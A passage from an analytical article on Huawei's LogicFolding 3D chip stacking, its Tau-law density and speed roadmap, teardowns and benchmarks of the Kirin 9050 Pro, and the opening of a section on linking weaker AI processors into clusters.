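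Designers using LogicFolding start with these critical paths and divide the gates along each one between the two dies, though Huawei did this only for selected paths in its first product. The clock network also gets smaller. Huawei reports that one core has less than half as many clock buffers and 25% less skew, which reduces the margin.

The foundry makes the two halves on separate wafers, each with its own transistors and wiring, and joins them by hybrid bonding. Each wafer ends in a very flat insulating surface dotted with copper pads. A bonding machine turns one wafer over, lines it up with the other to within half a micrometre, and presses them together. The insulating surfaces stick first. Heat then makes the copper expand, and opposite pads fuse into continuous metal. Hybrid bonding allows far more connections than solder bumps, which need room to spread.

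The distance between pads matters because if they are much further apart than the wires, the wires have to spread sideways to reach them, which adds back length that folding was supposed to save. Huawei calls the pitch of the bonds divided by the pitch of the top wiring layer the gear ratio, and the May paper recommends a ratio below about 3 and ideally 1. With a top layer at 720 nanometres and bonds at 1.5 micrometres, the ratio is 2.1. Ahmad and Wagner measured pitches of 1.9 and 4.6 micrometres in the two top layers of the previous chip, the Kirin 9030, so Huawei seems to have needed a much finer top layer for the new one.

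Both wired surfaces face inwards, so power and signals from outside have to come through the back of one die. They travel through copper columns called through-silicon vias, or TSVs, which Huawei makes less than 1.5 micrometres wide and less than 6 micrometres apart. The columns take space from transistors, and because they strain the surrounding silicon, designers also leave a gap around each one.

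Some connections will always fail, so the chip has spares and can reroute signals around faults. Huawei gives a failure rate below 100 per million TSVs and says it can repair 99.9% of the failures. At exactly those rates, a chip with 100,000 TSVs would have ten faulty ones on average, and about 1% of chips would have an unrepairable fault. With a million TSVs, nearly 10% would. Huawei says about 50 million bonds connect the dies, so each bond has to be much more reliable than a TSV. Only 10% to 15% of the bonds carry signals, and the others presumably supply power or just hold the dies together.

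By the paper's test, a circuit is worth folding only if shorter wires and a smaller area save more time than the vertical connections add. According to the paper, critical paths in phone chips and memory already pass, and more circuits will as the bonds get closer together.

### Finer bonds than TSMC's or Intel's

The TSMC and Intel pitches in this table come from gentic.news, which relays a SemiAnalysis comparison. The last column assumes a square grid of pads.

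| Technology | Bonding pitch | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2026 phone chip | 1.5 µm | 444,000 |
| Huawei, 2027 test chip | 1 µm | 1,000,000 |
| Huawei, planned within three years | 0.72 µm | 1,900,000 |
| TSMC SoIC, now | 6 µm | 28,000 |
| TSMC SoIC, for products in 2030 | 4.5 µm | 49,000 |
| Intel Foveros Direct, 2026 | 9 µm | 12,000 |

Huawei thus claims 16 times as many connections per square millimetre as TSMC and 36 times as many as Intel. Based on the Kirin 9030's cell dimensions and Huawei's statement that cells fill 68% of the chip's area, a pitch of 1.5 micrometres allows one connection for about every 40 simple gates, compared with one for every 630 at 6 micrometres. With the coarser pitch, a designer can connect a whole cache to a whole processor core, but can't easily send the middle of a critical path to another die and back.

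AMD divides its stacked chips by function. Its V-Cache, on sale since 2022, puts a die of extra SRAM above or below a processor die. In its MI350X AI processor, the lower dies handle cache, memory connections and data traffic while the upper ones compute. The critical paths inside each core therefore stay on one layer. LogicFolding splits the core itself across layers, which is much harder to design.

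The comparison isn't entirely fair to TSMC, because Huawei bonds whole wafers, whereas TSMC's SoIC products mostly attach individual dies to a wafer. Aligning two wafers once is easier than placing thousands of dies one by one, so wafer bonding usually achieves a finer pitch. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory, but flash runs cool and tolerates defects. Huawei would be the first to sell processors in large numbers with their logic split so finely. Futurum's *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership* judged that the claim would change the competition in packaging if it holds at scale.

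Sources disagree about whether sanctions forced Huawei to choose wafer bonding. B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, told TechSoda for its article *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* that Huawei favours it because equipment for attaching single dies is under strict export controls. Epoch AI lists the machines for both methods as free of such controls. Even without them, Huawei would have enough reason to choose wafer bonding for its finer pitch.

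### The targets for 2031

The clock speeds to 2029 come from He Tingbo's May paper, the density for 2030 from Epoch AI's account of the roadmap, and the 2031 speed from Silicon Semiconductor. Density is in millions of transistors per square millimetre of the chip's footprint.

| Year | Density | Fastest core | Stage in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 155 | 2.75 GHz | On sale |
| 2026 | 238 | 3.1 GHz | Working silicon |
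| 2027 | no figure | 3.39 GHz | Working silicon |
| 2028 | no figure | 3.71 GHz | Design |
| 2029 | no figure | 4 GHz | Design |
| 2030 | 292 | no figure | Target |
| 2031 | over 400 | over 5 GHz | Target |

Two layers at the 2025 density can hold at most 310 million transistors per square millimetre, so the jump in the final year requires a third layer, denser layers or both. More layers require bonding at lower temperatures, because each round of heating also affects the layers already in place. Huawei also wants its TSVs to end deeper in the wiring, which would free over 30% of the upper wiring for other signals. Both steps depend on TSV equipment, which export controls partly cover. The May paper leaves the date unclear. In one passage, density is expected to reach 400 million by 2031, while in another it will rise towards that figure between 2026 and 2035.

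Huawei describes the 2031 density as equivalent to a 1.4nm process. It calculates that density by dividing the number of transistors in the whole stack by the footprint of one die. This is a reasonable way to measure how much fits into a phone, but it doesn't measure how small the transistors are.

The way Huawei counts transistors also raises the figure. Its formula is

$$d = \frac{2}{\text{gate pitch} \times \text{cell height}}$$

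which assumes a transistor pair at every gate position. For the Kirin 9030's gate pitch of 57 nanometres and cell height of 228, it gives 154 million per square millimetre, practically the 155 in the table. Ahmad and Wagner got 113 million for the same chip with the usual industry measure, a weighted average of two common cells. By that measure Huawei's roadmap reaches 215 million in 2030 and 295 million in 2031. Spread over two layers, 295 million is about 148 million per square millimetre of silicon, slightly denser than the 5nm process TSMC introduced in 2020. Over three layers it is 98 million, less than SMIC manages today.

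Equal density also wouldn't guarantee equal performance. Real 1.4nm-class transistors switch with less energy than older ones, and a stack of older transistors needs two or three times as much processed silicon as a flat chip with the same footprint. Epoch AI expects the stacked chip to trail a flat 1.4nm chip in power efficiency, yield and cost. TSMC plans to produce its own 1.4nm-class chips in 2028, three years before Huawei's target.

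A deeper problem with calling this continuous scaling is that each added layer shortens the wires by less than the one before. If *n* equal layers share one footprint, typical wires shrink to 1/√n of their original length. The second layer therefore shortens them by 29%, the third by a further 18%, and the fourth by 13%. A classic generation of shrinking cut lengths by about 30% every time. To match that through folding alone, Huawei would have to double the layers each generation, from two to four to eight. Finer bonds and better software can postpone the problem by letting designers fold more of each layer, and the transistors may also improve, but the first fold is the cheapest and gives the largest gain.

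### Heat, faults and design software

The Next Web's report on the speech, *Huawei’s ‘chip queen’ returns from seven years in the shadows*, named heat, design tools and yield as the main hurdles, and Huawei has since responded to all three.

If a folded circuit uses the same power on half the footprint, each square millimetre has to shed twice the heat. Heat from one die must also pass through the other to reach the cooler. Huawei replied in September, when He (2026) argued in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* that chips use most of their energy to move signals rather than to compute, so shorter wires make them run cooler.

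The mechanism is sound, but the lower voltage saves more power than the shorter wires do directly. A signal path with time to spare can run at the old speed on a lower voltage, and power depends on the voltage squared. TechSoda reports that Huawei lowered the core voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts at equal performance, which alone saves 33%. Huawei claims a total saving of 41% for that core, so the shorter wires and other changes would have to cut the remaining power by about 12%. That fits the wire figures, which give a direct saving of 16% if signals use 80% of the energy and their wires are 20% shorter.

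The 41% claim changed between versions. The May paper called it a gain in power efficiency, while an abstract of V2 calls it a reduction in power consumption at equal performance. The second is a larger saving, because 41% more work per watt means only 29% less power for the same work. The later wording fits the voltage cut better, since the lower voltage alone would reduce power by more than 29%.

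Some of the power savings may come from running more hardware at a lower clock speed rather than from folding. Huawei says its AI unit delivers the same throughput as before at a 63% lower clock speed. Unless each arithmetic unit does more per clock cycle, that takes about 2.7 times as many units working in parallel. Stacking makes room for the extra units, but a large enough flat chip could also hold them.

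According to Huawei's May paper, "τ is a time law, not a joule law": faster circuits don't always use less power, and designers who use all the saved time to raise clock speeds may end up with a hotter chip. Huawei's roadmap to 5 gigahertz depends on that trade. AI processors will be even harder to cool. A phone chip using 10 watts over 140 square millimetres gives off about 0.07 watts per square millimetre, while Nvidia's Rubin gives off roughly 1.1, even without a second layer of logic stacked on it. Water cooling helps, but the heat still has to pass through the stack.

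Huawei claims a yield of "~100% with smart redundancy". This must refer to the vertical connections, since no foundry makes wafers without defects. The effect of stacking on die yield depends on how much silicon the chip uses. If 70% of flat phone chips work, 84% of dies half that size work, and both halves of a folded chip work 70% of the time, the same as the flat chip. Folding a circuit therefore lowers yield only through bonding failures. If Huawei instead stacks two full-sized dies to get twice the transistors, only 49% of the pairs work.

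Wafer bonding makes this worse because the factory can't pick out good dies first, so a good die is wasted if it faces a bad one. The loss is much greater for AI processors. At that defect density, about 35% of the Ascend 950's dies are perfect, so only 12% of stacked pairs would be. Switching off faulty cores makes many of the imperfect pairs usable, but a core folded across both dies is lost if either half fails.

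Two bonded wafers also differ from each other more than two parts of the same wafer do. One may have slightly faster transistors, so a signal can arrive too late or too early, which is just as harmful. He Tingbo lists this among the open problems. Huawei partly compensates by adjusting the clock's timing after the chip is made, which the company says improves performance by over 5% by itself.

Design software may be the slowest problem to solve. Existing programs let engineers assign large blocks to one die or the other and then lay out each die separately. Full folding requires software that places every gate in three dimensions while checking wires, timing and heat across both dies at once. The prototype from Peking University in Beijing does this. In early tests on open-source chip designs, it shortened total wiring by 30% compared with conventional software, according to a *South China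 Morning Post* report cited by TrendForce. Huawei has preliminary tools of its own, and the May paper calls better ones the most important investment for the next decade. In September the company expected work on bonding pitch, wafer warping, alignment and software to take another three to five years.

### Old idea or new product

The sharpest criticism came from G. Dan Hutcheson, vice chair of the research firm TechInsights. He wrote in TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* that there was "little new here" and that Huawei had "simply rebranded advanced packaging as LogicFolding". By his account, engineers have had ideas for stacking logic for five decades, but cost and heat kept them from catching on. Nvidia and TSMC similarly said that the industry had used such stacking for about a decade, according to Caixin Global (2026). Caixin illustrates the risks with Lakefield,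 a stacked laptop processor that Intel launched in 2020 and soon dropped, and attributes its failure to problems with heat and yield.

Hutcheson is right that the idea isn't new. He Tingbo's own reading list includes a 2015 paper on building transistors in stacked layers, and the "law" is mostly a new name for things chip designers already did. But Hutcheson doesn't address the scale of the change. Lakefield stacked whole functions with solder bumps, and splitting a processor core in two for a phone that sells in the millions is a different engineering task. Hutcheson was less dismissive about software. He called the progress of China's design-tool companies the biggest unknown and thought they could become a major disruptive force.

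Jensen Huang was more generous than Hutcheson, calling the technique a breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC. That view is unsurprising, since Nvidia is a TSMC customer and a Huawei competitor, but the distinction is sound. Huawei can't buy denser transistors, so a 55% rise in density per footprint is very valuable to it even at a high cost. A TSMC customer can get part of that gain from the next process node and may not want to pay for a second die.

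TSMC's customers can stack circuits too, and they would start with better transistors. Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's counting method to AMD's MI450X, which puts a 2nm-class die on a 3nm-class one, and got a theoretical 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026, more than Huawei's target for 2031. Nvidia's Feynman processors, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies as well. Epoch AI estimates that they would have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre if both layers use TSMC's A16 process, compared with 137 million for that year's unstacked Ascend chip.

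These chips would match Huawei's on density but not necessarily on wire length, because TSMC's coarser bonds don't suit splitting individual signal paths. Huawei could keep its lead on wire length for several years. Its rivals would benefit more from shorter wires if they followed, since wires get narrower and more resistive at each node and so account for more of the delay. But their denser logic would also produce more heat per square millimetre, which is a reason for them to wait.

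For AI processors, Huawei proposes stacking memory and power supply as well as logic. If the side of a square die doubles, its computing area quadruples, but the length of the edges through which it gets data and power only doubles. Folding logic alone makes this imbalance worse, because it adds computing capacity without adding any edge. The May paper proposes bonding memory directly to the face of the processor and bringing power in through the back, so that both can grow with the area. This would ease the shortage of edge space for HBM that limits Nvidia's packages, and stacking would add silicon without making the package wider and more likely to warp. This part of Huawei's plan most directly addresses the limit Liao described, and Nvidia could adopt it too. Epoch AI says that longer-term industry plans already include memory stacked directly on logic.

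Huawei's first AI processor with LogicFolding will be the Ascend 990, which TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* puts at around 2030, two years after Nvidia's Feynman. Until then, Huawei will refine the method on phone chips, which are smaller, cooler and cheaper to scrap, and its AI processors will have to make up for their weaker silicon in other ways.

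## What tests and teardowns of the Kirin 9050 Pro found

Huawei announced the Kirin 9050 Pro on 7 September 2026 with the Mate XT 2, a tri-fold phone that starts at 19,999 yuan (about $2,980). TechNode said it was the first time in six years that Huawei had presented a new Kirin at a flagship launch. The Mate XT 2 went on sale five days later. On 1 October Huawei put the chip in the most expensive versions of its main flagship, the Mate 90 Pro Max and Mate 90 RS.

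Liao expected SemiAnalysis and TechInsights to take the Kirin 9050 Pro apart, but neither seems to have published a teardown by early December. SemiAnalysis opened its own laboratory only recently, and the first image it released from there shows the older Kirin 9030 Pro. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also covers the older chip. TechInsights sells its detailed work to subscribers, so it may have examined the new chip privately.

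The public evidence therefore comes from two smaller groups. Geekerwan, a Chinese channel that reviews electronics, measured the chip's speed and power use inside phones and had a laboratory slice one open. Kurnal Insights, which photographs chips under a microscope, released pictures of both dies on 30 September. Technology sites relayed these findings, and some of their accounts contradict each other.

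### Huawei's claims and their baselines

Huawei compares the new chip with two different older ones, the Kirin 9020 and the Kirin 9030 Pro, and sometimes it compares whole phones.

| Huawei's claim | Compared with | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole phone 42% faster | Mate XTs, with a Kirin 9020 | Includes software and cloud services |
| One core 24% faster, all cores 52% faster | Kirin 9020 | Peak performance |
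| Graphics rendering 142% faster | Kirin 9020 | No details |
| Whole phone 31% faster | Previous Pro Max, with a Kirin 9030 Pro | Mate 90 Pro Max |
| Power down 66% (AI unit), 58% (graphics), 41% (fast processor cores) | Kirin 9030 Pro | Equal performance |
| Density up from 155 to 238 million transistors per mm² | Kirin 9030 Pro | Per mm² of footprint |

The 42% gain got the most attention but is the least useful figure for judging the chip, because it compares whole phones. The older phone used the Kirin 9020, which came before the 9030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026). Huawei credited the gain to software, hardware, chip and cloud working together, according to the news portal 凤凰网's *华为麒麟9050 Pro芯片发布* (2026). The Mate 90 range is another reason to ignore whole-phone figures. Huawei claims a 27% gain for the ordinary Mate 90, nearly as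 much as for the Pro Max, yet the ordinary model has a flat Kirin 9030, as 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reported.

The graphics claim has a similar problem, because more than half of the improvement had already arrived with the flat chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro. 萌壹菌 (2026) put that chip's graphics 76% ahead of the 9020's in *华为麒麟9030 Pro性能解禁！GPU暴涨76%，原神能效碾压高通*, a post on a platform for independent writers. Huawei says the 9050 Pro is another 40% faster. Together, the two figures give a gain of 146% (1.76 × 1.40 = 2.46), close to the advertised 142%.

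The reductions in power use are more informative because Huawei measured them against the direct predecessor at equal performance. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) gives the same three figures as He Tingbo's paper. But at a briefing in October, Huawei put the graphics power saving at 45% instead of 58%, according to 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*. The two numbers may come from different workloads, or from a test chip and a finished phone.

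Folding doesn't account for the whole graphics saving. Huawei also doubled the number of computing units in the graphics processor, so part of the saving probably comes from running more hardware at a lower clock speed and voltage, as with the AI unit. If the doubled units ran at half the clock speed, a voltage about 26% lower would be enough to produce the whole 45% saving.

### Two full-sized dies

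Kurnal's photographs show two dies of identical size, each 11.13 by 10.84 millimetres, or 120.65 square millimetres. The unstacked Kirin 9030S measures 122 square millimetres. Huawei therefore stacked two dies that are each about as big as a whole phone chip, rather than folding one phone chip to half its footprint, for a total of 241 square millimetres of silicon.

That makes yield a bigger problem. About 525 dies of this size fit on a wafer. At the 70% yield Epoch AI assumes, one wafer gives about 370 good flat chips, but two bonded wafers give only about 260 good pairs, so each folded chip uses almost three times as much wafer area as a flat one. The true figure is probably better, since manufacturers can repair caches with spare rows of memory cells.

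凤凰网's *麒麟9050 Pro拆开后完整展示韬定律* (2026) suggests that yield after stacking may still be low, because Huawei reserves the chip for its top models. This is weak evidence, since phone makers often do that for marketing reasons too. At the October briefing, Huawei said only that it would raise the yield with its partners.

Bùi summarises Geekerwan's findings in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Copper-to-copper hybrid bonds join the wiring of the two dies. About 80,000 through-silicon vias, copper columns that carry power and outside signals, run through the lower die to the substrate underneath. The columns and the gaps around them take up about 8% of the lower die's usable area, or roughly 120 square micrometres per column. At the failure rates Huawei gives, fewer than 1% of chips would have a faulty column that spare columns can't replace.

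The 80,000 columns are separate from the bonds between the dies. Huawei claims more than 50 million of these bonds, spaced 1.5 micrometres apart in both directions. That is consistent with Kurnal's independent measurement of the die, whose area of 120.65 square millimetres has room for 53.6 million bonds at that spacing.

Geekerwan identified the upper die's process as SMIC's N+3 and the lower die's as the older N+2. The commentator @Taog_1575 reached the same conclusion from Kurnal's photographs. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed it, but the choice would make sense because caches and input/output circuits gain little from a finer process, and Huawei could use older production lines for half of its silicon and save N+3 for the circuits that need it. AMD has sold processors with 7nm-class cache dies stacked on 5nm-class cores since 2023, so 凤凰网's article on the teardown is wrong to call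 a stack of two different nodes a world first.

### How much of the logic Huawei folded

According to both of 凤凰网's October articles, one die does all the computing while the other holds only SRAM and caches. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, similarly describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output, and asks how much logic Huawei has stacked. If this is right, the chip would be a lot like AMD's V-Cache processors, and Hutcheson's complaint that Huawei had renamed an existing kind of packaging would be stronger.

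Bùi gives a different account, in which every major block of the chip spans both dies. In the fastest processor core, most of the execution units, which do the arithmetic, are on the upper die, and the level 1 and level 2 caches are on the lower die, directly beneath the units that load and store data. The graphics processor, image processor, AI unit and modem are divided in the same way.

These descriptions are compatible if Huawei put each block's arithmetic on the upper die and its memory on the lower one. Every block would then span both dies, and the lower die would still be mostly cache. Bùi also lists input/output interfaces and clock generators on the lower die, which contradicts the claim that it holds only memory.

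Huawei's design differs from V-Cache in which caches it moves. AMD's extra die enlarges the level 3 cache, which a core checks only when its data isn't in levels 1 or 2, and which typically takes dozens of clock cycles to return data. A core uses its level 1 cache constantly and needs data back within about four cycles, or 1.3 nanoseconds at 3.1 gigahertz. The route to that cache and back can easily be the slowest path in the core. Xu Songyu, who manages Huawei's phone chip products, told the October briefing that the connections between a core and its first two levels of cache are typical critical paths, and that folding them made higher clock speeds possible.

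By Huawei's own count, more than 5 million of the bonds carry signals. If that is right, it also points to something finer than an ordinary cache connection. A cache connection that moves 512 bits at a time needs perhaps a thousand wires, so even a hundred of them would need only about 100,000. TSMC's current bonds, 6 micrometres apart, would allow fewer than 3.4 million connections of any kind on a die this size.

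Huawei probably used N+2, which is a reason to doubt that the lower die contains much logic. Gates made on an older process are usually slower, so Huawei would have little reason to put them in the middle of a path that sets the clock speed. The photographs also can't show how often a chain of gates crosses from one die to the other. To find out, a laboratory would have to trace the wiring through both dies or count the logic cells on the lower one. So far, outsiders have shown that Huawei separated cores from their closest caches, which is harder than what AMD does in the chips it sells but doesn't go as far as dividing logic gate by gate.

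### What the density figure means

Huawei's rise from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre is 53.5%, which many reports round up to 55%. Each square millimetre of footprint now has two square millimetres of silicon in it, so the density of the silicon is

$$\frac{238}{2} = 119 \text{ million per mm}^2$$

which is 23% lower than in the flat Kirin 9030 Pro. By Huawei's measure, the stack has room for about 28.7 billion transistors. A flat chip at the old density would need 185 square millimetres for the same number. Folding thus made the footprint 35% smaller but used 30% more silicon.

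Huawei's generous way of counting transistors also raises both figures. By the usual industry measure, the older chip has 113 million transistors per square millimetre. If the new chip's figure shrinks in proportion, it has about 175 million per square millimetre of footprint and 88 million per square millimetre of silicon. Notebookcheck's comparison, which implies a 90% gain, probably mixes two ways of counting. It sets Huawei's 238 million against 125 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro, which doesn't match the figure Huawei's formula gives for that chip.

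The formula gives a higher total for the new chip than Huawei's 238 million. It gives 154 million for N+3 and, with the gate pitch and cell height of N+2, 126 million for the lower die, which add up to 280 million. If the upper die counts in full, Huawei's total leaves only 84 million for the lower one, two-thirds of what the formula gives. The copper columns explain 8% of the shortfall. Input/output circuits, which use large transistors, could explain more of it.

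He Tingbo wrote that the rise matched everything Huawei had achieved through shrinking in the previous three years. By her formula, the step from N+2 to N+3 raised density by 22%, so the comparison is modest in terms of footprint, but it leaves out the cost of the second die. Shrinking fits more transistors into the same amount of silicon, whereas Huawei had to increase the silicon by a larger percentage than the transistor count.

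### Speed, power and heat

Geekerwan first tested the chip in the Mate XT 2, using Geekbench 7, a program that times a set of common computing tasks. The scores below come from 凤凰网's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026). Higher scores are better.

| Chip | Year | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | 2025 | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2024 | 2,520 | 8,571 |
| **Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro** | 2026 | 1,813 | 8,159 |
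| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 2023 | 1,987 | 7,126 |
| Huawei Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | 1,596 | 6,802 |

Huawei's scores are probably too low. Geekbench 7 wasn't yet adapted to Huawei's operating system, HarmonyOS, which held down the clock speeds of the faster cores during the test. The thin folding phone also cools its chip poorly. Geekerwan estimated that real performance was 10% to 15% higher. Amprazis (2026), in *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max*, found a listing from the larger phone with 1,528 points for one core and 6,169 for all cores, less than Geekerwan's scores for the old chip. Software must account for much of the shortfall, since the larger phone has the same processor as the folding phone and better cooling.

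Taken at face value, Geekerwan's scores put the new chip 14% ahead of the Kirin 9030 Pro on one core, almost the same as the 12.7% increase in clock speed. One would expect this if shorter paths let the clock run faster and little else changed. The gain on all cores is 20%, but some of that would have come without folding, because Huawei also changed the mix of cores. The old chip had one very fast core, four fast ones and four small ones. The new chip has one very fast core, six fast ones, four of which are tuned for efficiency, and two small ones. Seven cores can now run two tasks at once, up from five, which raises the total from 14 tasks to 16.

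Geekerwan's power measurement isolates the effect of folding better. At the same clock speed, the processor cores used over 30% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's, although neither the manufacturing process nor the design of the cores had changed much. The voltage cut that TechSoda reported would save about that much by itself. Huawei claims a 41% saving for its fast cores, but Geekerwan's figure covers more of the processor, so the two aren't far apart.

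In October Geekerwan tested gaming on the Mate 90 Pro Max. The phone ran *Genshin Impact*, a demanding open-world game, at a steady 60 frames per second while drawing 4.2 watts in total, according to the Chinese technology site TechWeb's *跳出摩尔定律* (2026). 萌壹菌 had reported 4.9 watts for a phone with the older chip at a lower resolution. Per pixel, the new phone used about 30% less power, including the screen. The phones and test conditions differed, so this is only a rough check on Huawei's claims, but the result is consistent with them.

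Results were less clear-cut in two other games. *Wuthering Waves* ran faster and used less power than on the previous model, but only at a low resolution, because its developer hadn't yet adapted it to the phone. In *Neverness to Everness*, the phone gained more than ten frames per second but drew about 0.4 watts more.

Nearly all the power a phone draws turns into heat, so the *Genshin Impact* result also means folding hasn't made the phone run hotter overall. 萌壹菌 recorded up to 42°C on the older phone. Lower total heat doesn't rule out hot spots where busy circuits on both dies overlap, and 雷峰网 noted in mid-October that hot spots and sustained performance still needed testing.

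### The gap to Apple and Qualcomm

Analysts at the research firm Bernstein estimated that the Kirin 9050 Pro had cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to about three. They called it an underrated breakthrough, though they expected yield and heat to remain problems at large scale.

The multi-core Geekbench scores are consistent with a three-year gap. The new chip scores 5% higher than the A17 Pro, which Apple released exactly three years earlier. On a single core, it is 33% slower than the A17 Pro. Apple's single-core score rose by about 12% a year between the A17 Pro and the A19 Pro. If its scores had risen at the same rate before then, Apple would have reached Huawei's current single-core score around 2020, or 2021 if Geekerwan's correction is right, which makes the single-core gap five or six years.

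The scores also suggest that the gap closed by less than Bernstein thinks. Huawei's single-core score rose 14%, barely more than Apple's average yearly gain, and its multi-core score rose 20%, compared with 14% for Apple. At those rates, Huawei made up less than half a year on Apple. Bernstein may have given more weight to efficiency, where the new chip improved most.

The chip looks much more competitive in games. TechWeb reported that it ran *Genshin Impact* more efficiently than some phones with the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, Qualcomm's flagship chip of 2025, and nearly as efficiently as the A19 Pro and some phones with Qualcomm's newest generation of chips. But a limit of 60 frames per second hides how much faster the rival chips could run, and phones often run the same game at different resolutions. TechWeb's report is also enthusiastic, and the September scores include no 2026 chip from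 Apple or Qualcomm.

There is a physical reason why Huawei's chip looks better in games. A graphics processor splits its work among many units, so a designer with enough silicon can add units and run them at a slower, more efficient speed. A single core has to finish one chain of operations quickly, which depends on how fast the transistors switch. On the same day as Huawei, Xiaomi, another Chinese company, announced its own phone chip, built on a 3nm process that sanctions keep from Huawei. The fastest cores in Xiaomi's chip reach 4.35 gigahertz, 40% more than Huawei's.

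According to Downing, Bloomberg reported in early October that Qualcomm would license the patents behind LogicFolding. That would be a reversal, because Huawei depended on Qualcomm for its flagship processors after losing access to TSMC. But a patent licence doesn't commit Qualcomm to making a folded chip. Companies also take licences to avoid lawsuits, and these two already had a patent agreement from 2020. To make one, Qualcomm would need a foundry that can bond wafers as finely as Huawei's supplier does, which TSMC doesn't yet offer. Still, Qualcomm would hardly need a licence if LogicFolding were only a new name, so the report counts against that view.

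### What a phone chip can show about AI processors

The Kirin 9050 Pro shows that Huawei's suppliers can bond complete wafers with tens of millions of contacts and turn them into a commercial product, and that a folded processor can use much less power. Both matter for AI processors, and AI arithmetic suits the method because, like graphics, it divides well among many units. Geekerwan measured 67.7 trillion simple operations per second on the phone's AI unit, 133% more than the 29 trillion it gave for the Kirin 9030 Pro and close to the 140% increase Huawei claimed.

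Phone tests can't show whether the method will withstand the heat of a data centre. Even if all 4.2 watts in the *Genshin Impact* test came from the processor, it would give off only 0.035 watts per square millimetre of footprint. Nvidia's Rubin gives off about thirty times as much for the same area. A phone also runs under heavy load for minutes at a time, whereas an AI processor may run near full power for years. Repeated heating and cooling strains the copper joints, and by early December the folded chip had been on sale for less than three months, too short a time to show how well the joints last.

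Size is another obstacle, since the Ascend 950's dies are more than three times as large as the Kirin's. Huawei can absorb the cost of an expensive processor in a phone that sells for 19,999 yuan in limited numbers, but it wants hundreds of thousands of AI processors, each with several times as much silicon.

The phone is even weaker evidence about memory, which limits Huawei's AI processors more than anything else. Xiaomi's new phone chip can read up to 113.8 gigabytes per second from its memory, while Rubin reads 22 terabytes per second, almost 200 times as much. Huawei advertises that the Kirin 9050 Pro can run an AI model with 30 billion parameters, but the chip does so by keeping most of them in the phone's storage and loading only those it needs. That works for one user, but a data centre serving thousands of people at once needs nearly all the parameters all the time, so it would still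 need fast memory for the whole model.

Xu Songyu said in October that Huawei already had its 2027 Kirin chip and that every test so far had met expectations. Faster clock speeds in that chip would show that folding can improve a second time. A folded chip in Huawei's cheaper phones would be a better sign for AI processors, because Huawei could hardly afford that unless most of the stacked pairs worked.

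## Linking many weaker AI chips into one system

Huawei doesn't plan to fold its AI processors until around 2030, so until then it has to get more out of flat ones. DeepTech describes Liao's answer as giving up competing with Nvidia processor against processor and relying on clusters, with hardware and software that work closely together. China Daily's *Tau Scaling Law to rewrite rules for chip performance growth* (2026) contains a similar sentence, but attributes it to Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association.

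Other Huawei leaders had already taken the same position. Ren Zhengfei said in June 2025 that Huawei's single chip was "still behind the U.S. by a generation" and that the company used "cluster computing to supplement single chips", according to Reuters' *Huawei CEO Says Chips Lag Nvidia's but Touts Workarounds* (2025). Xu (2025) explained in a conference speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, that he expected China to lag in process nodes for a relatively long time, so Huawei had to build its computing power from the nodes it could get.

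### Why the chips don't simply add up

To run one AI model on many chips, software divides the calculation into pieces. Each chip works on its piece, sends its results to the others, and waits for the results it needs before it can go on. Suppose a step of training would take one chip a time *T*, and *n* chips share the work evenly but then spend a time *C* exchanging results. The speed-up is

$$S = \frac{T}{T/n + C}$$

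If a step takes 100 seconds on one chip, and chips sharing the work need 0.05 seconds to exchange data, 100 chips finish it in 1.05 seconds, which is 95 times as fast. With 1,000 chips it takes 0.15 seconds (667 times as fast), and with 10,000 it takes 0.06 seconds (1,667 times). Adding more chips can't raise the speed-up above 2,000 times, because the exchange alone takes 0.05 seconds.

Suppose the chips are seven times slower, roughly the Ascend 950's gap to Nvidia's B300 on paper, according to Epoch AI's comparison. If the exchange still takes 0.05 seconds, seven times as many chips can do the same job. But a bigger group usually needs longer to exchange its results. If *C* doubles to 0.1 seconds, Huawei needs 737 slow chips instead of 700 to match 100 fast ones, and 14,000 instead of 7,000 to match 1,000. Using weaker chips is therefore manageable for moderate jobs but becomes a severe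 handicap for the largest ones.

Stalls add more delay because the whole group has to wait for its slowest chip. If each chip has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a brief stall during a step, a group of 72 stalls in 7% of steps, a group of 384 in 32%, and a group of 8,192 in almost all of them. Software can start the next calculation while results are still travelling, so *C* should count only the part of the exchange that doesn't overlap with calculation.

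### CloudMatrix384, the 2025 system

Huawei's first large system of this kind, launched in spring 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C processors. A single fast network connects all the processors and lets them share memory, an arrangement Huawei calls a supernode or SuperPoD. The hardware is called Atlas 900, and Huawei Cloud rents it out as CloudMatrix384. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Liao is one of its two corresponding authors.

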